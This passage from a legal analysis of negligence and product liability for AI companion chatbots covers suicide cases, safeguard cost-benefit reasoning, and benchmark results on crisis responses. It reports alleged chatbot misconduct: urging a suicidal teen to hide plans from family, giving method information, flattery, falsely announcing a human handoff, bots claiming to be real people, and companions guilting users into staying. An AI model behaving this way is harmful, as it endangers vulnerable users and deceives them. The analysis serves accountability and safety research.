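| Connecticut, SB 5 | January 1, 2027 | Unclear; a breach is an unfair trade practice |
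| Idaho, S 1297 | July 1, 2027 | Unclear; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Georgia, SB 540 | July 1, 2027 | Unclear; civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |

When a statute does not make clear whether individuals can sue under it, the answer depends on who may collect the damages or penalties, or on whether the state's consumer law lets individuals sue. Even if they cannot sue under the statute, they are not barred from bringing a negligence claim.

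### Is obeying the law a defense?

Courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum standard of care, so a jury can consider compliance as evidence of reasonable care but may find it insufficient. SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their requirements add to an operator's duties under other law and do not relieve the operator of those duties. A company that showed a teenager in crisis the required three-hour reminder could still be negligent because of what the chatbot wrote between reminders.

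A defendant's best California precedent is probably *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin without understanding the English warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to warn in Spanish, because regulators required warnings only in English. Chatbot companies could argue that courts should likewise defer to the legislature's detailed choices, such as how often to remind users that they are talking to software. The argument is weaker for chatbots because the legislature expressly left other duties in place.

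Florida law is more favorable to defendants in product cases. Section 768.1256 of the Florida Statutes creates a presumption that a product is not defective if it complied with government safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Until such a rule covers companion chatbots in Florida, the presumption will be of little use to their makers.

### A company's own rules and promises

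Plaintiffs often try to hold a company to its own standards. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. Those rules do not set the legal standard, because a company may require more of itself than the law does, and treating every violation as proof of negligence would encourage companies to write vaguer rules.

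For chatbots, the most important such rules may be model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on self-harm twice in the year before Adam's death, moving from refusing such conversations toward continuing them. If that is true, the earlier rule would help show that OpenAI recognized the danger and had a stricter alternative. OpenAI could argue that refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also do harm, so it may have made the changes for safety reasons.

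Another company's rules can also be evidence of reasonable care. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders of Character Technologies formed the company to get around Google's safety protocols after Google refused to release LaMDA. A jury could see that refusal as what a careful company would do, although Google may also have been protecting its reputation.

Public promises can matter more than internal rules, because users and parents may rely on them. SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their crisis protocols, which makes such promises more common. If Tern promised parents on its website that a crisis line appears whenever a user mentions suicide, Owen's mother could compare that promise with the testers' report.

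### Guidance and expert witnesses

Guidance from public agencies and professional bodies does not bind a company unless a law adopts it, but it can show which risks were known and when. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI that mentions emotional entanglement with AI systems. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly two months later. OpenAI could fairly answer that the guide identifies the risk without specifying what a chatbot should do about it. The American Psychological Association published its advisory on using chatbots for mental health in November 2025, so it can help the Habib family but not the Raines.

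A jury would usually hear about such documents from expert witnesses. In an ordinary negligence case, jurors can often judge care by common sense, and they may not need an expert to see that encouraging a suicidal boy is dangerous. They are more likely to need expert help with technical questions, such as whether software could have recognized a crisis spread over several months of messages.

No licensing body or established profession defines good practice for companion chatbots, so lawyers will have to combine several kinds of expertise. A psychiatrist can explain how to respond to a suicidal teenager but may not know whether software can do so reliably for millions of people. An engineer may understand the software but lack the clinical knowledge. California judges must exclude speculative expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and federal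 judges apply a similar test of reliability. An expert who says that a different model would have behaved more safely will therefore want tests to support that claim.

### Improvements made after the injury

Companies often add safeguards after a death, and plaintiffs would like to tell the jury about them. The law limits this evidence because a company might hesitate to make its product safer if the change would be treated as an admission of fault.

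Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff may not use a later improvement to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. A court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes that it was, and a well-advised company will usually concede this. If *Garcia* had gone to trial, the rule would probably have prevented the plaintiff from using Character.AI's later restrictions on open-ended chats for minors to prove the main issues.

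California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code excludes later improvements as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. A passenger had blamed a crash on a defective aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had since switched to a stronger metal. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

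The same OpenAI update could therefore be admissible in state court in San Francisco but not in federal court there. A jury in the coordinated state cases could consider the update on the strict liability claims but be instructed to ignore it on negligence, which jurors may find difficult. In *Lyons*, a federal case, Rule 407 would generally exclude it on both types of claim.

The rules cover only measures taken after the injury in question. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations, announced in October 2025, came after the injury in Adam Raine's case but before Mathias Habib died, so the rules don't stop Habib's family from raising in court whether it worked. Under Rule 407, several federal courts also admit a company's own post-injury investigation of what went wrong, because an investigation is not itself a repair. Some admit evidence of post-injury changes that the law required,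 because the company did not choose to make them.

OpenAI thus has another reason to persuade Judge Schulman that ChatGPT is a service. If the strict liability claims fail, *Ault* would no longer help the families, and section 1151 would keep evidence of most of OpenAI's later safeguards out of the trial.

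## Which safeguards could a court treat as reasonable?

Statutes settle only a few points, so lawyers will mostly argue about whether a precaution was worth the burden. The best-known American test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Keeping someone aboard during working hours would have been a small burden, and the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand found the barge's owner partly to blame.

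Hand didn't expect an exact calculation, having written in 1940 that such factors are "practically not susceptible of any quantitative estimate", and nobody knows how many deaths a crisis message prevents. The calculation should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent, not all the harm that users suffer. Much of the burden may fall on users, who lose privacy or conversations they valued. California's standard jury instruction doesn't mention the formula, but lawyers on both sides can still use it to organize their arguments.

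### Detecting a user in crisis

Several other safeguards depend on software that scores a message or a whole conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. The company decides which score triggers a response. A lower threshold identifies more people in danger but also flags more people who are not.

Suppose Tern, the invented assistant that Owen used, has 1,000,000 weekly users, and 0.15% of them (1,500 people) are at risk, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that catches 90% of the people at risk finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms. Only about 12% of the 11,335 alerts are for people at risk.

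Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Suppose we value the annoyance of seeing a hotline message at ten cents per flagged user, and preventing a death at $10 million, a little less than the figure US regulators commonly use. The annoyance would total about $1,130 a week, so the messages would be worthwhile if they prevented one death every 170 years. Even if we valued the annoyance at ten times as much, one death every 17 years would be enough.

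Suppose the company calls the police about every flagged user, and each call costs $1,000 in officers' time and distress to the person visited. The calls would cost more than $11 million a week and would have to prevent more than one death a week to be worthwhile. Police visits can also go badly, and people who hear about them may stop confiding in the chatbot, or in anyone. All these prices are invented, but a police call is so much more burdensome than a message that a jury could reasonably require the message and not the call.

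Human review could remove many false alarms before anyone contacts the police or a parent. If each review took ten minutes, Tern would need about 47 full-time reviewers for its million users. At the same rate, a product with 800 million weekly users would need nearly 38,000. A company of that size will probably send reviewers only the most alarming conversations, so it will miss some people in danger.

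Tern's makers therefore can't use the false-alarm argument to excuse a crisis message that failed in long chats. Even if the message had also appeared to thousands of people discussing sad novels, those people could have closed it and continued chatting.

### What the chatbot does after detecting a crisis

The easiest safeguard to justify is refusing to provide instructions for suicide or self-harm. This barely affects ordinary users, apart from an occasional novelist or researcher. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse such requests and show local crisis services instead, but the training has not always worked. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which testers posing as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm received harmful content 44% of the time.

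Chatbots now almost always refer users who disclose suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, at least in their first reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever a reply recommended outside help, the simulated user declined it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

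The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one example, the simulated user preferred to keep talking to Claude Opus 5, which replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about the user's safety.

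A plaintiff could argue that a single referral is not reasonable care, especially since people in crisis often refuse the first offer of help. But Nepal and colleagues do not know how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals almost indefinitely, yet asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Asking this question costs a chatbot company almost nothing, and a suicide-prevention expert could tell a jury that it is standard practice in training for laypeople.

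Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public apps, including two sold as companions. The researchers, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, used a language model to play six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. Every product went through 120 conversations of 20 turns. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked harmful replies, such as those that glorified suicide or encouraged the user to rely on the chatbot instead of professional care.

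The table shows how many conversations contained at least five harmful marks.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps also referred users to crisis help far less often than the general assistants did (5.4% against 82.9%). When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5 improved, but Replika's average number of harmful marks rose from 6 to 18. Recognizing the crisis did not guarantee a safe reply, since Grok 4.3 fully recognized it in 85% of conversations and still did badly.

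This test helps plaintiffs because it put similar users in front of different products. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 can mostly avoid harmful replies, Character Technologies can hardly say that such replies are unavoidable. A defendant could attack the method because an OpenAI model scored the replies, including those from an OpenAI product, and the clinical and other experts reviewed the definitions of harm but not the scores. The simulated users also spoke like people in Singapore, and one reply could receive several marks. These flaws could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and 92.5%. The timing is a bigger problem for the families, because the researchers tested products from 2026, and Sewell Setzer died in February 2024.

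*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side and specified what a good reply should contain. The best model met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, its reply still omitted a recommended step toward help, such as a specific crisis service. Most of those replies did offer some other route to help. On calming the user down, the best model scored 74.6% and the median model 46.0%.

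A plaintiff would use these scores to show that a better precaution existed, as the owners of the lost barges did with radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The defense would point out that the leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, comes from Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI, the researchers' employer, in 2025.

Smaller companies may be further behind. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, describes a test of 29 commercial chatbot apps on simulated suicidal crises. None gave an adequate response, and 48% were fully inadequate. A small developer could cite these results as evidence of industry custom, but custom would not bind the jury.

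Some plaintiffs want a chatbot to do more than recommend help. Mathias Habib's family complains that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. Ending the conversation is hard to defend as a general rule, because the user may have nobody else to talk to. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to do so with users who might be about to harm themselves. A better rule might require the chatbot to drop the role-play or topic but keep talking about safety.

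Passing the user to a trained person is more promising but expensive, for the reasons in the Tern calculation. A company that cannot provide this should at least not claim that it does. The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT announced a handoff that never happened. If so, OpenAI could have removed the false message at almost no cost.

### Long conversations

A language model bases its reply on the conversation so far, so months of intimate or despairing chat can make more such replies likely. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In the DistressBench test, models scored 74.2% in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in longer ones, most of which had only three. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges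 in which people tried to provoke Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into failing. The model failed at least once in 18 of them, most often through sycophancy. These conversations are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such failures, but they suggest that a short test can miss them.

By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the latest changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is hard to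 tell. It also found no meaningful change in how much users liked ordinary replies, which would help a plaintiff argue that the burden of adding these safeguards is small.

Nepal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In all five pairs of chatbot versions they could compare, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner, and in the two OpenAI pairs it persisted for about half as long. These results may not conflict with OpenAI's, since OpenAI tested replies against its own definition of safety and used its own safety systems. But a jury shouldn't assume that a newer model is safer in every respect.

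There is a strong case for requiring safeguards that hold in long conversations, because the people who confide in a chatbot for months are the ones who depend on those safeguards. The case is strongest for conversations that took place after OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Adam Raine died that April, before the acknowledgment, so his parents would need evidence that OpenAI already knew of the weakness or should have found it. The testers' report gives Owen's mother such evidence.

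### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

ChatGPT's parental controls can alert a parent when a linked teenage account shows signs of acute distress. In May 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to do so, and OpenAI aims for a decision within an hour. If they approve, the contact receives a short message, without transcripts, saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in.

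This design avoids the worst drawbacks in the Tern calculation because a person checks each alert, the user chooses the recipient, and the contents of the chats stay private. The design also makes it difficult for a competitor to argue that such alerts are unworkable.

The main weakness is that the alert works only for people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a reporter's colleague created a new account without seeing any mention of the feature, and that ChatGPT's voice mode at first denied it existed. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, said people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that a company that built such a tool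 should offer it to every new user, before any crisis.

Requiring alerts without consent is harder to justify. A teenager who expects the chatbot to inform his parents may stop writing about suicide, and in some families the parents cause the distress. Even so, Owen's mother could say that she wanted only the option of alerts. Tern can hardly rely on the objection about unwilling teenagers if it never offered her a linked account, because she might have told Owen about the alerts from the start.

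### Age checks and barring minors

Companies can establish a user's age by asking for a date of birth, checking an identity document or a selfie, or predicting age from behavior. Prediction is the least intrusive method that doesn't rely on users' honesty. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day the user is active and the age of the account. An account that appears to belong to someone under eighteen moves to a version with teen protections. An adult misjudged as a minor can take a live selfie or upload an ID through an outside company, which deletes the image within seven days.

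OpenAI's age-detection software makes mistakes in both directions. It at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that rate would put 12 million minors in the adult version. Some adults complained that they were placed in teen mode and had to give up privacy to get out (TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*).

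The balance of errors should depend on what the adult version contains. A 12% error rate is tolerable if that version differs only slightly from the one for minors, but much harder to defend if it offers erotica. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotica, and The Decoder reports that the company's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it. One of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in early March 2026. If it had launched the mode and a teenager had come to harm, the warning would have been powerful evidence of breach.

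Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for users under eighteen by November 25, 2025. Before then, it limited them to two hours a day and lowered the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced a new age-checking system (Fortune (2025)). In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, formally requested information from four companion chatbot companies, after which Chub AI withdrew its service from Australian users.

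Families will argue that Character.AI could have set age limits from the beginning. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law says in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that they should have been part of the original release. The burden of age limits looks small next to the danger, because a teenager who can't chat with a fictional character loses entertainment, and Character.AI could still offer videos and stories.

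The defense has better arguments against an age limit than lost revenue. In one survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to the review of suicide risk assessment cited above. These are self-reports from students, not young teenagers, but they suggest that taking away a companion can also do harm. Teenagers may also move to something worse. The law firm CMS reports that smaller developers set up services to attract those whom Character.AI had barred, and advertised them on social media. An age limit also does not protect adults such as Zane Shamblin.

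Barring minors from general assistants would be excessive, because millions of students use them for schoolwork, as Adam Raine did at first. A court is more likely to expect an age check and a more cautious version for teenagers, as OpenAI now has. A jury could reasonably expect more of an app made for conversation with invented characters.

### Romantic and sexual role-play

A ban on sexual role-play with minors has the strongest case of any limit on content. It deprives teenagers of nothing that a court would want to protect, and companies can build it into the teen version. ChatGPT for Teens reduces sexual, romantic and violent role-play. Some competitors were slower to set such limits. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that xAI put a sexually explicit companion in its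 Grok app while the iOS version was rated for ages twelve and over.

Romance without sex is harder to regulate. Teenagers have long written love stories with each other, and a crude filter would block a fifteen-year-old from writing one with a chatbot. The danger is greater when the chatbot plays the user's own partner for several months, as Sewell Setzer's favorite Character allegedly did. The argument for banning romantic role-play for adults is weak. A company could instead stop the role-play when the user writes about suicide.

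That exception matters more than the type of character. In the test by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI's "Therapist" did slightly worse than its "Bully Cheerleader" and "Best Friend". All three ran on the same underlying model and none was a romantic partner, so removing romantic characters would leave the crisis problem largely in place.

### Breaks, memory and flattery

OpenAI shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. They cost the company almost nothing, but users can easily dismiss them, and there seems to be little evidence that they prevent serious harm. OpenAI would say that a reminder would not have reduced the hours Adam Raine allegedly spent on ChatGPT, and it may be right. A hard limit on session length would have more effect, but it could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis unless the company makes an exception.

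Breaks also fail if the chatbot pleads with the user to stay. Knox and colleagues describe users who feel guilty about neglecting their Replika companions, and companions whose messages express hurt or fear when users try to leave. Training a chatbot to say goodbye gracefully is less burdensome than limiting users' hours. Knox and colleagues also mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Some of these pets died if their owners neglected them, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and moved out. A company that must end its service to teenagers could give its companions a similar ending.

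Memory can be dangerous because a chatbot that stores a user's confidences can seem to know the user better than a close relative does. But it is also useful for safety, since a chatbot that stores nothing cannot connect a user's question with despair the user expressed a week earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries suggest a compromise in which the company keeps a short record of warning signs but does not use it to deepen the relationship. A plaintiff who asks for less memory and better detection should explain which facts the product ought to keep.

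Limits on flattery have fewer drawbacks. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage human contact when a user says he prefers ChatGPT to people, the opposite of what it allegedly told Adam Raine about his brother. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated scoring rated 97% of the new model's replies as acceptable, up from 50% for the August 2025 version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, so an independent expert would have to confirm these results. Some users do lose something they value. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers.

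A defendant could argue that experts disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone in distress. OpenAI reports that clinicians rating the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. That argument is fair for a borderline reply but weak for one that urges a suicidal teenager to keep a secret from his family, which no responsible clinician would recommend.

### Testing before release

The case for testing is unusually strong under the Hand formula because the only burden on users is a delay. Liao and colleagues ran their study on 960 simulated conversations, and a company the size of OpenAI could run many more in a day. The company needs to simulate long conversations and include users who refuse help. It also needs to repeat the tests after each important change, because Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions can do worse.

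General medical tests are not enough, because a company could score very well on one without having tested for the danger in these lawsuits. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the questions in existing tests of health AI and found that fewer than 0.7% concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts, only nine appeared in tests that simulate conversation.

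*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that the companies test for suicide risk internally but generally do not publish the results. Families will usually need discovery to find out what a company tested and what it learned. OpenAI publishes some scores. In October 2025, its automated tests rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies acceptable in deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the conversations were chosen to be difficult, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use.

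*When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that regulators should require companies to show that their companion chatbots recognize warning signs and respond well, and to repeat the tests after major updates. Until a legislature requires this, a jury can ask whether a careful company would have run such tests voluntarily. To their credit, Tern's makers tested their crisis message, but they did not fix the problem before Owen was hurt.

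### How strong is the case for each safeguard?

The rankings below assume a product with many users, some of them teenagers, and conversations that took place in 2026. For earlier deaths, a plaintiff would also have to show that the safeguard was feasible at the time.

| Safeguard | Case for requiring it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give instructions for suicide or self-harm | Very strong | Costs ordinary users almost nothing |
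| Crisis referral when a user discloses suicidal thoughts | Very strong | Nearly universal, and a false alarm does little harm |
| No sexual role-play with minors | Very strong | Protects children at little cost |
| Crisis testing before each major release | Strong | Cheap, and newer models can do worse |
| Safeguards that hold in long conversations | Strong | Long-term users depend on them most |
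| Age checks with a teen version | Strong | Already in use, though errors and privacy costs remain |
| Limits on flattery and on discouraging human contact | Fairly strong | Feasible, but the line is hard to draw |
| Offering alerts to a parent or trusted contact | Fairly strong | Already in use, but only helps people who sign up |
| Barring minors from open-ended chat | Moderate for companion apps, weak for general assistants | Teenagers may lose support or move to riskier apps |
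| Handoff to a trained person | Moderate | Effective review needs many staff |
| Turning off memory | Moderate for minors, weak for adults | Can also hide warning signs |
| Break reminders | Weak alone | Cheap, but easy to ignore |
| Ending the conversation in a crisis | Weak | May leave the user alone |
| Calling the police after every automated alert | Very weak | Most alerts are wrong, and police visits can do harm |

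## Is a chatbot a product, and when is its design defective?

A strict liability claim over a chatbot's design fails unless the chatbot is a product and the design is defective. Courts disagree about whether software can be a product, especially when the harm came from words.

### Ideas and their containers

Judges developed product liability for physical goods such as power tools and soda bottles. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the law in its influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

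In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the book's tangible parts, its paper and ink, were a product but the information in it was not. The judges worried that authors and publishers would share fewer ideas if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been.

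The judges also had to explain why other courts had treated inaccurate flight charts as products. They compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might resemble the chart if it fails to do what its designers intended. That remark is not binding because the case did not involve software.

*James v. Meow Media* (2002) extended the same reasoning to electronic media. Michael Carneal, a fourteen-year-old in Kentucky, shot and killed three students at his high school, and the victims' parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. The federal appeals court held that a game cartridge or cassette may be a product, but that the ideas that allegedly moved Carneal to kill were not products.

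### From books to apps

An app is easier to treat as a product when the claim does not concern the ideas it conveys. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the plaintiff alleged that the Lyft app had distracted a driver, who then hit him. A Florida trial judge ruled at summary judgment that the app was a product, because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it conveyed.

Social media is harder to classify because a platform both delivers other people's posts and keeps users scrolling. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered hundreds of suits on behalf of children against the largest platforms. Ruling on motions to dismiss, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether each feature was more like personal property or more like ideas and free expression, rather than labeling the platforms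 as a whole. DLA Piper (2024) reports that many of the design claims survived, including those over weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to closing an account.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway relied on both rulings. Florida's Supreme Court has never defined "product" for strict liability, and in new situations it looks at the doctrine's aims and at what other states have done. She found that Garcia complained about both what the Characters wrote and how the company had built the app. "These harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects," she wrote, so she let the design claims go forward. Morrison Foerster sees the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming less reluctant to treat software as a product.

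If courts took the quoted sentence literally, it could allow too many claims. The parents in *James* could also have said that their children died only because a company sold a violent game without checking the buyer's age. Judge Conway limited her reasoning by excluding claims that arise from ideas or expressions within the app, but she did not have to separate those from design claims at that stage. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that the missing age check or the human mannerisms, and not only what the Characters said, contributed to Sewell's death.

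### California's divided judges

In October 2023, a month before the federal ruling, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court reached the opposite conclusion on very similar allegations. She was ruling on a demurrer under California law in *Social Media Cases* (2023). She explained that courts created product liability because injured people often had no contract with the manufacturer and could rarely prove it had been careless. Social media companies deal directly with their users, and the plaintiffs accused them of knowingly harming children, so she saw no need for a doctrine that imposes liability without proof of fault.

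She also thought the platforms varied too much from user to user for the usual tests of defect. Everyone expects a lawn mower to cut grass, but a grandmother may use social media to see photos of her grandchildren while a business uses it to find customers, and the algorithm adapts to each of them. She wrote that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She dismissed the product claims but let the negligence claim proceed. In March 2026, a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

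Other California judges have disagreed. In *Neville v. Snap* (2024), families blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other users. The Los Angeles judge refused to dismiss the product claims and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". Rulings on Facebook and Uber have also differed.

Morgan Mitruka reviews these rulings in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* and argues that Judge Kuhl confused the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and every user of a platform gets the same software, even if no two see the same posts. The argument carries over to chatbots, since one model typically serves millions of people. But a chatbot composes its own replies, unlike a hammer, which its user controls. That makes a chatbot look more like a service, because each user receives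 something made for them, and it also makes the company more responsible for what they receive.

Judge Schulman, who oversees the ChatGPT cases, does not have to follow any of these trial-court rulings. Judge Kuhl's ruling is the most useful to OpenAI, since ChatGPT adapts to its users even more than a feed does and serves at least as many purposes. Her argument would apply less well to Character.AI, which people use mainly to talk to characters. Judge Schulman could also go feature by feature, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did, which seems more sensible for a product that has a memory setting and also expresses opinions.

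### When the maker's model writes the words

In *Winter*, the American publisher had neither written nor edited the mushroom book. A chatbot company's own software generates the replies, and the company's training shapes them, so the ideas in the replies are harder to separate from the product that delivers them. Judge Conway treated human mannerisms as part of the design, although a stutter or an "Uhm" in a chat is text, like the rest of the reply.

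The table sorts the main allegations in *Garcia* and *Raine*. The examples from *Garcia* come from the order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. How to classify the mixed cases is open to argument.

| Case | Allegation | Design or content? |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | No check of users' ages | Design |
| *Garcia* | No way to report a problem or exclude indecent content | Design |
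| *Garcia* | Characters stutter and appear to type | Design, according to the judge |
| *Garcia* | Characters insist they are real people | Mixed: a false statement, but a common one |
| *Garcia* | Sexual messages and remarks about suicide | Content |
| *Raine* | Memory stored Adam's confidences | Design |
| *Raine* | Conversations continued despite hundreds of flags | Design |
| *Raine* | Heightened sycophancy | Mixed: visible only in words, but a result of training |
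| *Raine* | ChatGPT urged Adam to keep his plans from his family | Content, unless it was part of a pattern |
| *Raine* | ChatGPT answered questions about methods | Content, though refusing was technically possible |
| *Raine* | OpenAI shortened its safety testing | Neither: company conduct, which suits negligence |

A judge could ask whether the company can fix the problem without banning a subject. An age check or a crisis message would easily pass this test, because users could still discuss anything, including suicide. A rule against gloomy philosophy would fail because it targets an idea. The Habib family's allegation that ChatGPT introduced dark thoughts about existence comes close to objecting to an idea, so their lawyers would do better to emphasize how the chatbot behaved once Mathias was in danger.

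Repetition is another useful sign of a design defect. One cruel sentence may be a fluke, but if a chatbot responds to despair with flattery in a quarter of its conversations, the company can measure the tendency and train the model differently. A tendency isn't always a defect, since people don't generally treat a newspaper's editorial slant as one. That comparison is fair for a chatbot that leans toward a political opinion, but it is less convincing for a habit that serves to keep the user typing and works equally well whatever the conversation is about.

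The chart cases could help someone who asked ChatGPT for facts and got false answers, because he relied on them much as a pilot relies on a chart. But the Restatement criticizes those cases and would treat a false chart as a misrepresentation instead. Most companion cases also don't fit the analogy; Adam Raine's parents, for example, do not complain that ChatGPT was inaccurate.

Even if a judge accepts that a chatbot's reply is part of the product's design, the company may argue that the Constitution protects the reply as speech.

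### Settling the question by statute

A legislature could declare that AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would do so nationwide. It would let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design and inadequate warnings, among other things. It would also restrict contract terms that waive a developer's liability and allow stronger state laws.

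The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, courts would still have to decide when a chatbot's design is defective.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems, whether supplied on a device or over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A company that substantially modifies an older product can bring it under the new rules, so frequent updates will probably bring most chatbots under them before long.

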